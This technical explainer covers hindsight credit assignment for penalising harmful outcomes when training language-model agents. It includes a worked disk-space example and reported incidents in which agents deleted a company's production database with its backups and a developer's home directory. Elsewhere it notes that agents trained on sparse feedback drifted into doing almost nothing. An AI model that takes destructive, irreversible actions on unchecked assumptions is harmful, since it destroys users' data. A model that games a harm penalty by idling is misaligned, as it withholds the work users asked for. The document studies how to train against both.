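# Hindsight credit assignment for safety penalties in language-model agents

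## What is the credit problem when an agent's episode ends in harm?

Hindsight credit assignment is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. It estimates how much an earlier action contributed to an outcome from how likely that action was, given that the outcome occurred. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) introduced the technique on small illustrative tasks. Since early 2026, researchers have adapted it to language-model agents, which carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a command line or a browser. Nearly all of that work concerns whether the agent completes its task. A developer who penalises an agent whenever a run ends in harm has a similar problem, because they must decide which of the agent's decisions to penalise.

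Credit assignment means dividing responsibility for an outcome among the actions that came before it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who raised it in 1961. They find that later authors agree on the informal idea but not on a mathematical definition of credit. Hindsight credit assignment is one of several proposals.

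### An episode, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space. The agent lists the largest folders, empties caches and removes old installers. At step 6, it finds a folder of backup archives and assumes, without checking, that the user's cloud storage holds a second copy. At step 38, still short of the space the user wanted, it deletes the folder. There is no second copy, so the user loses their only backup. In steps 39 and 40, the agent reports the freed space and closes the task.

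The example is invented, but similar incidents have happened. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, wiped the company's live database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent afterwards wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. An agent's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what went on in the model. The company's founder put more of the blame on the provider, which stored the backups on the same volume as the data. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage. In another case, described in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing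 deletion safeguards*, an agent was testing a safeguard against dangerous deletions. Its test and its cleanup step used the same variable name, and the cleanup deleted the developer's home directory.

An *episode* is one complete run of this kind, from the instruction to the end. A *step* is one decision by the agent, including its reasoning and action, plus the reply it receives. The *history* is the model's full input when it chooses a step: the instruction, its own earlier messages and all tool output so far. It does not include the true state of the disk or cloud account, which the agent sees only through its commands. The *policy*, written π(a|s), is the model treated as a probability distribution over actions a, given a history s.

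The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Here the only reward is a safety penalty of −1, which the trainer gives at the end if a check labels the episode harmful; otherwise the return is 0. The average return from a history is then the negative of the chance that the episode will end in harm.

The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after that action minus the average expected return from the same history. If, for example, 2 per cent of continuations from the history before step 6 end in harm, and 10 per cent do once the agent has made its assumption, the assumption has an advantage of −0.10 − (−0.02) = −0.08. Emptying the browser cache at step 12 does not change the chance of harm, so its advantage is zero.

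Training uses these advantages through the *policy gradient*. For each action the trainer computes the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that action more likely, and multiplies it by the advantage. Leaving out discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, the rule is

∇J = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where J is the expected return, A the advantage, E an average over episodes, and the sum runs over the steps. A positive advantage makes an action likelier next time and a negative one makes it less likely.

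### One penalty for forty steps

The training algorithm receives only the episode's final return of −1, not the advantage of each step. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, uses the whole return in place of each advantage, so it penalizes all 40 steps equally, including the useful listing of folders, the emptied cache, the wrong assumption, the deletion and the closing message.

This is correct on average. An action that makes no difference to harm appears in harmful and harmless episodes in the same proportion as its alternatives, so the updates cancel out over enough episodes. But that takes many episodes, because the updates vary so much from one episode to the next. Harutyunyan and colleagues list this variance first among the faults of ordinary methods.

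For language models the common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Earlier practice trained a second model, a critic, to predict the return. That model was usually about as large as the policy itself, and it was hard to make accurate at every token (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) when only the last token received a score. GRPO does without it. The trainer runs several episodes of the same task and compares them:

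advantage of an episode = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take eight episodes of the disk-space task, of which one ends in harm. The rewards are −1 once and 0 seven times, and their mean is −0.125. The harmful episode lies 0.875 below the mean and each of the others 0.125 above it. The average squared distance is 0.109, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.331. This gives

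- harmful episode: −0.875 / 0.331 = −2.65
- each harmless episode: 0.125 / 0.331 = +0.38

(Software that computes the standard deviation with 7 in the denominator instead of 8 gets −2.47 and +0.35.) GRPO then assigns that number to every token the model wrote in the episode, as *Self-Credit* (2026) describes for agents. Steps 12 and 38 of the harmful episode therefore both get −2.65. If the agent made the same unchecked assumption in one of the seven harmless episodes but found enough space before it reached the backup folder, training rewards the assumption with +0.38.

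When all eight episodes contain the same step after the same history, the pushes on that step cancel, since −2.65 + 7 × 0.38 = 0 up to rounding. If every episode opens with an identical command, that command therefore gets no net penalty. After the first few steps, though, the episodes differ in wording and tool replies, so the other episodes in the group no longer offset the push on a given step.

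A larger penalty does not help. With −10 in place of −1, the mean and the standard deviation both grow tenfold and the advantages stay at −2.65 and +0.38. This holds as long as nothing else varies in the group. Suppose instead that the trainer also rewards success: four of the harmless episodes free enough space and earn +1, three fail and earn 0, and the harmful one ends at −1 or at −10. The formula then gives these advantages:

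| Episode | Harmful reward −1 | Harmful reward −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (one) | −1.98 | −2.62 |
| Harmless, task failed (three) | −0.54 | +0.21 |
| Harmless, task done (four) | +0.90 | +0.50 |

The tenfold penalty strengthens the push against the harmful episode by a third. In a group of eight, that push can never go beyond −2.65. The penalty also causes training to reinforce the three failed episodes, and it nearly halves the reward for doing the task well.

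Several papers object to dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division weights questions unequally by difficulty, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a group split 7 to 1, whose small standard deviation inflates the advantages. Without the division, the two values above would be −0.875 and +0.125. This is in line with *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which puts the reduction at nearly a factor of three for groups of eight.

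The inflation may be welcome for a safety penalty. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when rewards take only two values, the strength of the whole update equals the rewards' standard deviation under GRPO and their variance under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation. A group with one harmful episode in eight therefore produces an update 66 per cent as strong as an evenly split group does under GRPO, and 44 per cent as strong under Dr. GRPO. A group with no harmful episode gives no signal about harm under either method, and most groups are of this kind when harm is rare.

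The original GRPO objective also divides by output length, which weakens the safety penalty on each token of a long episode. A harmful episode with twice as many tokens gets half the penalty per token. Dr. GRPO removes this division as well. Neither change solves the credit problem, because every step of an episode still gets the same advantage.

### Why agents are harder than single answers

The same crude rule has worked well in mathematics, where the model writes one answer and a checker marks it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. It argues that credit assignment for agents is a different kind of problem. The argument is about task success, but most of it also applies when the final reward is a penalty.

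The most visible difference is the number of steps. By Zhang's figures, an answer to a school mathematics problem takes 200 to 800 tokens in a single turn, and a competition problem may take 30,000. An episode on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair, takes from 20 to more than 100 turns and can use 500,000 tokens or more. A wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct calls after it. The size of the effect is less certain. Zhang writes in one passage of the survey that the signal for each action is about a hundred times worse with 100 turns, but later writes that there is no such general multiplier, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together. The later passage is more careful. Zhang also cites the RAGEN experiment, in which agents that received sparse feedback at the end of each episode fell into repetitive, safe behaviour.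 A safety penalty could have the same effect, and an agent that had learned to do almost nothing would still score well on harm.

An agent's action at one step may be several hundred tokens of reasoning and a command, so two episodes will seldom contain the same action. This makes it hard to judge an action by counting what followed it, as a program can in a board game, where the same move from the same position recurs many times. The actions also differ in kind, from choosing a plan or a tool to filling in the tool's parameters and tidying the output. Zhang describes the actions that determine the outcome as rare and often impossible to recognise in advance.

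Tool replies add randomness to an episode's outcome: a request may time out, a web page may have changed since the last visit, or a program may give a different result on a second run. In the example, if one large download folder had been unlocked at step 20, the agent would have had the space it needed and left the backup alone. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that credit estimates for single steps are unreliable because the return that follows a step also depends on later actions, the environment and the length of the episode. The trainer cannot always rerun the episode from step 20, because that requires restoring the disk, the network and every other hidden condition as well as the text history.

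The outcome also comes late. Thirty-two steps separate the assumption from the deletion, and nothing at step 6 looked like an error. A line of algebra can be right or wrong when the model writes it, but a tool call can often be judged only by its consequences. Zhang adds a distinction that matters for blame. An agent that could have checked the cloud account but did not made a bad decision, while an agent with no means of checking lacked information that no action could have supplied. According to the survey, most current methods do not separate the two cases.

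### Ways to divide the penalty

Researchers have tried four main remedies. The first is a learned critic, which predicts the return from each history, so that a fall in the prediction marks a bad step. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) traces this approach from the older method PPO to the agent method ArCHer. The second is a judge, often another language model, that scores each step. The third is comparison at shared states, used in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which finds identical situations across a group of episodes and compares the actions the agent took there. The fourth is hindsight, which starts from the outcome and works back to the actions.

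Harutyunyan and colleagues present the last of these as a reversal of the usual question. A critic estimates how an action will affect what comes later, whereas they ask, "given an outcome, how relevant were past decisions?" They measure relevance by comparing an action's probability under the policy alone with its probability once the outcome is known. Emptying the browser cache should be about as common in episodes that destroy a backup as in episodes that do not, while the unchecked assumption should be much more common in those that do. For a safety penalty, the question is therefore how likely each earlier action was, given that the episode ended in harm.

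## How does hindsight credit assignment turn an outcome into credit?

Harutyunyan and colleagues developed their method for rewards in general, and a safety penalty is one kind of reward. They begin by identifying four faults in the usual way of judging an action, which is to estimate the average return that follows it.

The first is variance, because averaging whole returns takes many episodes, as it does with REINFORCE. To use fewer, many methods *bootstrap*, which means they follow the episode for a few steps and replace the rest of the return with a learned prediction from the state reached. This works only if that state, as the agent sees it, contains everything relevant to the future. When two different situations look the same to the agent, the prediction averages over both, and the earlier choice that led to one or the other gets no credit.

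A third fault is that TD(λ), the standard compromise between these two approaches, uses time as its only measure of relevance. It gives more recent actions a larger share of a later reward. In the disk-space example, the deletion at step 38 would get most of the blame and the assumption at step 6 almost none. Finally, all these methods estimate an action's value only from episodes that contain it. If the policy rarely takes the action, the estimate stays poor, even when other episodes contain useful information about it.

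### The hindsight distribution

The method rests on the *hindsight distribution*, h, which is the probability of each action at a state, given an outcome that occurred later. Harutyunyan and colleagues define it for two kinds of outcome. One is the state y that the agent reaches k steps later, and the other is the return z of the episode from that point on:

- state-conditioned: hₖ(a|s, y) = P(A₀ = a | S₀ = s, Sₖ = y)
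- return-conditioned: h_z(a|s, z) = P(A₀ = a | S₀ = s, Z = z)

Here A₀ is the action the agent takes at s, Sₖ is the state k steps later, and Z is the return. Any step of an episode can be the starting point. In a language-model agent, the state s is the history. Both probabilities refer to episodes that the current policy produces, so h changes whenever the policy does.

Bayes' rule connects h to the effect of an action. The probability that the agent takes action a at s and that outcome y follows can be written in two ways:

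π(a|s) · P(y|s, a) = P(y|s) · h(a|s, y)

Dividing both sides by π(a|s) · P(y|s) gives

h(a|s, y) / π(a|s) = P(y|s, a) / P(y|s)

The left side is the *hindsight ratio*. The right side is how many times as likely the outcome is after this action as it is on average from the same state. The two are equal, so a model that guesses past actions can replace one that predicts the future.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disk-space agent earns 1 if it frees enough space and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for harm. It starts by either listing the largest folders, with probability 0.2, or emptying caches, with probability 0.8. Of 100 episodes, 20 begin with the listing and 18 of these succeed. The other 80 begin with the caches and 32 succeed. Of the 50 successes, 18 began with the listing, so h for the listing is 18/50 = 0.36.

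| First action | π | Chance of success after it | h, given success | Hindsight ratio h/π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List folders | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Empty caches | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

The ratio for the listing is 1.8, because the probability of success is 0.9 after the listing and 0.5 on average. Most successful episodes still began with the caches, because the policy usually begins that way. Counting actions in successful episodes would therefore favour the wrong action, and dividing by π corrects for this.

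### Two ways to use the ratio

Theorem 1 of the paper rewrites the value of an action, Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking a at s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ · hₖ(a|s, Sₖ)/π(a|s) · Rₖ ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, Rₖ is the reward k steps later, and γ is the discount factor. The sum starts at k = 1 because h is conditioned on a state that comes after the action. The theorem holds for every action with π(a|s) > 0.

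The expectation covers all episodes that the policy produces from s, whatever their first action. In the example, half of all episodes succeed, so the value of listing the folders is 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the value of emptying caches is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A success that began with emptying caches also counts towards the estimate for listing the folders, which is how the method makes up for missing counterfactuals.

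Subtracting the average of Q over actions gives the advantage, in which each later reward has weight h/π − 1. If the action did not change the probability of reaching the state where the agent earned the reward, h/π is 1, so the reward has zero weight and adds no noise to the estimate.

Theorem 2 uses the return and turns the ratio upside down. It gives the value of the state, V(s), which is the average return from s under the policy:

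V(s) = E[ Z · π(a|s)/h_z(a|s, Z) ]

This expectation covers only episodes that begin with action a. The plain average of Z over the same episodes is Q(s, a), so the advantage is

A(s, a) = E[ (1 − π(a|s)/h_z(a|s, Z)) · Z ]

The two theorems use opposite ratios because they start from different sets of episodes. The first starts from episodes sampled under the whole policy, where an outcome occurs with frequency P(y|s). Multiplying by h/π converts this to P(y|s, a), the frequency the trainer needs to value action a. Theorem 2 starts from episodes that begin with a and uses π/h to recover the average over all actions. Which ratio applies doesn't depend on whether the outcome is a state or a return, and Harutyunyan and colleagues prove both versions for each in an appendix.

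In the example, an episode that lists the folders first and succeeds gets the credit 1 − 1/1.8 = 0.44. One that empties caches first and succeeds gets 1 − 1/0.8 = −0.25. Failed episodes get 0 because their return is 0. The average credit over successes and failures is 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.40 for listing the folders and 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.10 for emptying caches. These averages equal the true advantages, 0.9 − 0.5 and 0.4 − 0.5.

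Theorem 2 holds only if h_z(a|s, z) is above 0 for every return z that the policy can produce from s, which means that action a must be able to lead to every return that the other actions can lead to. Suppose that failure now has a return of −1 and that episodes which begin with the listing always succeed. The average return is then 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, and the listing has a true advantage of 0.96. The formula in Theorem 2 leaves out the failures because none of them occur in episodes that begin with the listing. It therefore gives a V of 0.52 and an advantage of 0.48, half the true advantage. The formula in Theorem 1 still gives the right answer because it assigns failures a weight of 0 when calculating the listing's value.

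*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) extends the estimators to any information about the future and gives the general condition that knowing the outcome must not rule out any action the policy could have taken. The paper's counterexample is an "outcome" that is the action itself, which fails the condition because knowing that action rules out all the others.

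This kind of reweighting is called importance sampling. Statisticians use it for rare events, where a plain average would need an impractical number of samples. Harutyunyan and colleagues give this advantage as a motive for their method, because an agent should update its estimates quickly when it encounters a new and significant outcome. The benefit depends on an accurate h, which the trainer has to learn from the same episodes.

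### The two algorithms

The state-conditioned algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy for a fixed number of steps and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. For every pair of an earlier and a later state, train h to predict the action that the agent took at the earlier one.
3. Train one predictor for the return from each state and another for the immediate reward.
4. At each state, compute an estimate of Q for every available action. It consists of the predicted immediate reward, the later rewards multiplied by their hindsight ratios, and the predicted return from the last state, multiplied by its own ratio.
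5. Change the policy along Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s), which raises the probability of actions with high estimates, including actions that the agent did not take.

Training h is ordinary supervised learning with a cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action taken. If 36 per cent of the episodes with a certain outcome began with the listing, the average loss is lowest when the model gives the listing a probability of 0.36. Nobody has to label which action was responsible. To avoid learning a separate h for each delay k, "Hindsight Credit Assignment" also derives a version for reaching a state at any later time, with more weight on shorter delays. The results still hold if the weight of a delay falls at the same rate as the discount.

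The return-conditioned algorithm is shorter:

1. Run a complete episode.
2. At each step, add up the rewards from there to the end to obtain Z.
3. Train h_z to predict the action taken from the state and Z. Where returns vary continuously, sort them into a few bins first.
4. Multiply ∇log π of the action taken by (1 − π/h_z) · Z and change the policy in that direction.

This version needs no prediction of future returns at all. It changes the policy through the sampled action only, as REINFORCE does.

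The quantity that step 4 subtracts from the return, b = Z · π/h_z, serves as a *baseline*. Trainers subtract a baseline from the return to reduce variance. Normally it must not depend on the action taken or on anything the action affects, because that can bias the gradient. This baseline depends on both. Theorem 2 shows why it is nevertheless safe: over all episodes that begin with a given action, b averages V(s), which is the same number for every action. In the example, it averages 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 after the listing and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 after the caches. Its expected contribution to the gradient is therefore

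Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) · V(s) = V(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = 0

The last step holds because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. The proof assumes the exact h. With a learned h, the average of b can differ between actions, which would bias the gradient.

The new baseline can lower variance. An ordinary baseline would subtract V(s) = 0.5 from every return in the example. An episode that empties caches first and succeeds would then get +0.5, although the action lowers the chance of success, and only the failures would correct this over many episodes. The hindsight credit for the same episode is −0.25, which already has the right sign. The standard deviation of the credit falls from 0.49 to 0.12 for episodes that begin with the caches, and from 0.30 to 0.13 for those that begin with the listing. This reduction is not guaranteed in general because, as Mesnard and colleagues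 point out, the reweighting adds variance of its own. If an action very rarely leads to some outcome, π/h is large, and a single such episode can dominate the estimate.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that h should be easier to learn than a model of the environment, because the model of h only has to choose among actions, which are usually far fewer than the possible states, and a given future state often has only a few plausible past actions behind it. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper doubted that this would hold outside toy tasks, particularly since h depends on the policy. Researchers still regard learning h as a central difficulty. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* that the correct h shifts as the policy changes, so the model of h has to keep adjusting.

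### Three diagnostic tasks

The experiments compare both forms of the method with an advantage actor-critic, a policy-gradient method with a learned critic, on three small tasks, each built to expose some of the four faults. Every result is an average over 100 independent runs. The experiments used no discounting and trained h alongside the policy. The baseline used the best of four learning rates, while the parameters for both forms of hindsight credit assignment were set informally.

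*Shortcut* is a chain of states with a reward of 1 at the end and a penalty of −1 per step. In each state, one action jumps straight to the final state and the other moves one place along the chain. There is also a 10 per cent chance of jumping to the end whichever action is taken. On a chain of length five, the state-conditioned form learned to take the shortcut faster than the actor-critic. A second test used 1,000 episodes from a fixed policy to compare the estimated advantage of the shortcut with its exact value. When the policy seldom took the shortcut, the ordinary estimate had little data to use, and the hindsight estimates stayed larger and closer to the exact value, as one would expect if episodes along the chain also help to estimate the value of the shortcut.

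In the *Delayed Effect* task, the first action decides which of two final states the agent will reach, one with a reward and one with a penalty. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) rebuilds the task with a reward of +1 and a penalty of −1. The intermediate states look the same on both routes, so the agent cannot tell which route it is on, and the rewards in those states are only noise around zero.

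In a chain of length three, with full returns and noise with a standard deviation of 2, the actor-critic adds all the noise along the chain to the value of the first action. The state-conditioned form mostly avoids this. The intermediate states carry no information about the first action, so their hindsight ratio is close to 1 for every action and their rewards cancel out of the update. This form performed best of the three methods as the noise varied. The return-conditioned form did about as well as the actor-critic. It conditions on the total return, including the noise, so it must learn how the noise is distributed before it can isolate the effect of the first action. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe this as no easier than learning the values directly.

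Another version of the task is harder to interpret. Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the noise, lengthened the chain to five and let each method bootstrap after three steps, while the agent was still among the identical states. The actor-critic failed, as they expected, but the state-conditioned form learned the task. An exact h would not have helped, because the identical states contain no information about which action the agent took. The paper's appendix attributes the success to h learning faster than the policy. While the policy still prefers the bad action, the predicted return from the identical states is negative, and h has already overshot π for that action because it occurs so often. The ratio h/π is therefore above 1, and multiplying it by the negative prediction discourages the bad action. The effect persisted across learning rates and starting values, but it does not support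 the theory because it comes from an error in h. One reviewer of the paper was disappointed that the explanation amounted to "a quirk of the learning dynamics".

*Ambiguous Bandit* has no delay. Each of two actions usually leads to its own state and occasionally to the other one's. The states pay random rewards with means of 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so a single reward is weak evidence of which action is better. When the agent could see which state it had reached, both forms learned faster than the actor-critic. Hiding the state removed the state-conditioned form's advantage, because that form had nothing informative left to condition on. The return-conditioned form still did better than the actor-critic, because a high reward remains more likely after the better action.

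The choice of outcome matters a good deal because noisy rewards undermined the return-conditioned form and hidden states undermined the state-conditioned one. The return-conditioned form was also sensitive to the number of bins, which was three for Delayed Effect and ten elsewhere.

All three tasks have a handful of states and two actions per decision. According to Schubert, the public code stores the state-conditioned h as a table with an entry for every pair of states and every action. It also has no predictor for the immediate reward, and instead multiplies that reward by a hindsight ratio, as it does with every other reward. If the published curves come from that code, the experiments tested a slightly different algorithm from the one in the paper. The reviewers asked for at least one experiment on a standard benchmark, but the final version contains none. Harutyunyan and colleagues left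 to future research the question of whether the method scales to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace the tables.

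## What does the estimate say when the outcome is a harmful event?

Let H be the event that an episode ends in harm. The return is −1 if H occurs and 0 otherwise, which makes the general formulas short enough to check by hand. In *TreeHCA*, Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026) define the hindsight ratio for any outcome with a positive probability, including harm, but they train their agents only to answer questions correctly. Neither they nor Harutyunyan and colleagues work through a penalty for rare harm, so the formulas below substitute H into their results. The probabilities are invented.

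Let ρ stand for the hindsight ratio of action a at history s. With H as the outcome, it is

ρ = h(a|s, H) / π(a|s) = P(H|s, a) / P(H|s)

P(H|s) is the *harm probability*, the chance that the episode will end in H if the current policy continues from s. P(H|s, a) is the same chance once the agent has taken action a. Since each harmful episode returns −1, the advantage is

A(s, a) = P(H|s) − P(H|s, a) = P(H|s) · (1 − ρ)

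An action with a ratio above 1 is riskier than the policy's average and has a negative advantage.

### One decision with three options

Suppose the disk-space agent finds a folder of old files. It can ask the user what to do, run a read-only check such as listing the contents, or use a wildcard delete, which removes every file whose name matches a pattern. To get the probability of harm before the decision, we multiply the probability of each action by the probability that harm follows it, then add the results: 0.70 × 0.002 + 0.25 × 0.004 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0124.

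| Action | π | Harm probability after it | h, given harm | Ratio ρ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 0.70 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.16 | +0.0104 |
| Read-only check | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.32 | +0.0084 |
| Wildcard delete | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 16.1 | −0.1876 |

The policy chooses the delete action 5 per cent of the time, but 81 per cent of the harmful episodes contain it. The three advantages add up to zero when weighted by π, as advantages always do.

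The hindsight ratio is a *relative risk*, a term from epidemiology. Epidemiologists usually compare people exposed to something with people who were not, whereas the hindsight ratio compares an action with the average over all actions, including the action itself. Dividing the odds of the delete among harmful episodes (0.81 to 0.19) by its odds under the policy (0.05 to 0.95) gives the usual relative risk, about 79. The delete is therefore about 79 times as risky as the average of the other two actions, and 16 times as risky as the policy as a whole.

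### Scoring only the action taken

The return-conditioned credit, (1 − π/h) · Z, is 0 in every harmless episode, because the return Z is 0. In a harmful one Z is −1 and the credit is 1/ρ − 1:

- ask the user: 1/0.161 − 1 = +5.2
- read-only check: 1/0.323 − 1 = +2.1
- wildcard delete: 1/16.1 − 1 = −0.94

An agent that asked the user in an episode that later ended in harm therefore gets a reward of 5.2 for asking, more than five times the size of the penalty. This is correct on average, though it looks perverse. Asking has a small positive advantage of 0.0104. Harmless episodes contribute nothing, so all of that advantage must come from the one episode in 500 in which harm follows the question. The credit in a harmful episode is A(s, a)/P(H|s, a), which is 0.0104/0.002 = 5.2.

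The return-conditioned credit is unbiased, but when harm is rare it can be noisier than the plain penalty it was meant to improve on. One measure of this noise is the second moment, the average squared weight that an episode puts on the action. For the plain penalty it is 0.0124, because the weight is −1 in 1.24 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest. For the return-conditioned credit it is 0.051, about four times as much. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the episodes in which the agent asked and harm followed anyway, which make up about one in 700.

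The return-conditioned form also fails for perfectly safe actions, which break the condition of Theorem 2. If asking the user never led to harm, its true advantage would be +0.011, but the return-conditioned form would give it 0. Training would still make asking more likely, because it would make the delete less likely, but more slowly than it should.

A trainer can reduce the noise by adding a constant to every return so that a harmless episode earns +1 and a harmful one earns 0. This does not change the advantages. In a harmless episode, the credit for the delete is now −0.23, and the credits for asking and checking are about +0.010 and +0.008. The second moment falls to 0.0023. The same shift would be a bad idea for the plain return because it raises the second moment from 0.0124 to 0.99.

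The shift reduces random noise but makes the credit sensitive to errors in h, so h must be very accurate. The share of episodes that contain the question is 0.707 among harmless episodes and 0.700 under the policy. A model that estimates the first share at 0.69 gives asking a credit of −0.014, which has the wrong sign.

### Scoring every action

For a single event H, the form that updates every action has a simple relation to the ordinary policy gradient.

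Pick at random one of the episodes that pass through s and end in H, and the action in it is by definition a draw from h. Now take the all-actions update for a harmful episode. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, it equals

−Σₐ ρ(a) ∇π(a|s) = −Σₐ h(a|s, H) ∇log π(a|s)

The right side is the average of −∇log π(A|s) when A is drawn from h. REINFORCE uses the same term for a return of −1, and the A in a harmful episode is a draw from h. In a harmless episode both updates are zero. The all-actions form therefore replaces REINFORCE's single draw with the average over all draws, and the two have the same expected value.

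The table shows how much each method changes the policy's action scores after one harmful episode in which the agent asked the user. The example uses a policy with one adjustable score per action, a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities, and a learning rate of 1.

| Method | Ask the user | Read-only check | Wildcard delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty (REINFORCE) | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
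| Return-conditioned, action taken only | +1.56 | −1.30 | −0.26 |
| All actions | +0.59 | +0.17 | −0.76 |

The plain penalty wrongly discourages the question and slightly encourages the delete. The return-conditioned form corrects both errors but wrongly discourages the harmless check. Only the all-actions form moves all three scores in the right direction, and it makes the same changes whichever action preceded the harm.

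The all-actions form reduces noise only modestly. The average squared length of its update is 0.0117, compared with 0.0158 for the plain penalty, a reduction of 26 per cent. The return-conditioned form is noisier than both, at 0.0233. The rest of the noise comes from whether the episode ends in harm, and averaging over actions does not remove it. The 26 per cent reduction is for a single step. Over an episode of 40 steps, the total depends on how the updates at different steps vary together.

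Earlier analyses of related estimators reach similar conclusions. *Hindsight Network Credit Assignment* (2020) uses the law of total variance to split an update's variance into a part due to the inputs to the decision and a part that remains once those inputs are fixed. Hindsight reduces only the second part. *Variance Reduced Advantage Estimation with δ Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) also finds lower variance than with plain returns, under certain assumptions about its learned models. It adds that errors common to all actions tend to cancel, because the changes in the action probabilities must sum to zero.

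These figures assume an exact h. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise describes the all-actions update as unbiased when the credit function is perfectly accurate. If the trainer instead fits h to the present episode alone, the best fit gives probability 1 to the action taken, and the all-actions update becomes identical to the plain penalty. To improve on the plain penalty, h must learn from other episodes which actions tend to precede harm at the same or similar histories. When an agent's histories rarely repeat, any improvement depends on how well the model of h generalises.

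### A harm critic has the same information

A developer could skip hindsight and train a critic to predict harm. If the critic outputs P(H|s, a) for every action, averaging over the policy gives P(H|s). Dividing P(H|s, a) by P(H|s) gives ρ, and multiplying ρ by π gives h. Conversely, dividing h by π gives ρ, and multiplying ρ by P(H|s) gives the harm probability for each action. Mukherjee and colleagues write the ratio for success as the value of the action divided by the value of the history. In *GraphHCA*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) compute the ratio from success probabilities and note that these are also the value function of the policy that produced the episodes.

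Unlike the critic, h alone does not indicate the scale of the risk. If all three harm probabilities in the example were ten times smaller, h and the ratios would stay the same, but every advantage would shrink tenfold. A ratio of 16 can therefore describe a serious danger or a negligible one. The all-actions update still reflects the scale through the frequency of harmful episodes, because only those produce an update.

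The critic, by contrast, can provide a training signal on every episode. In the example, four out of five wildcard deletes do no harm, but an exact critic still gives each of them an advantage of −0.1876. Even if it scores only the action taken, the average squared length of its update is 0.0026, about a sixth of that for the plain penalty. A trainer who has an exact h and also knows P(H|s) can compute the same advantages, so with perfect estimates there is no reason to prefer hindsight to a critic. The case for hindsight depends on h being easier to learn than the probability of harm. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not test this for rare events.

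### Why a fixed habit gets no blame

Since h is a probability, it is at most 1, so the hindsight ratio h/π is at most 1/π. For the wildcard delete, that limit is 1/0.05 = 20, and its ratio of 16.1 is already close. In the next table, the harm probabilities stay the same, but the policy uses the delete more often and the other two actions keep the same proportion to each other.

| Probability of the delete | Harm probability before the choice | Ceiling 1/π | Ratio of the delete | Advantage of the delete |
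|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 20 | 16.1 | −0.188 |
| 0.50 | 0.101 | 2 | 1.98 | −0.099 |
| 0.95 | 0.190 | 1.053 | 1.052 | −0.010 |
| 1.00 | 0.200 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The delete is equally dangerous in all four rows. From the top row to the bottom, the policy becomes sixteen times as harmful, but the blame for each delete falls to zero. If the policy always takes an action, that action's probability is 1 whether or not harm occurs, so its ratio is 1 and its advantage is 0, even if it is the sole cause of the harm. An agent that always deletes without checking for a second copy would get no blame for this habit, and the blame would go to whichever of its choices still vary.

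Other methods share this limit. An exact harm critic also gives zero, because an advantage compares an action with the policy's own average. In GRPO, the updates to an identical opening command likewise cancel across the group. This dependence on the policy can also penalize a low-risk action. Once training has eliminated the delete, the harm probability before the decision falls to 0.0025. The read-only check's ratio then rises from 0.32 to 1.58 and its advantage becomes negative, although its own risk has not changed.

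One could compare the action with something other than the policy. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, replay an episode with some of its actions replaced and measure how the outcome changes. They consider drawing the replacements at random, from a fixed reference policy, or from the agent's own policy. They use the agent's own policy throughout training, which tests whether the specific action mattered compared with what the agent typically does. In the example, choosing each of the three actions with equal probability would give an average harm probability of 0.069. The delete would be 2.9 times as risky as that average, however often the policy used it.

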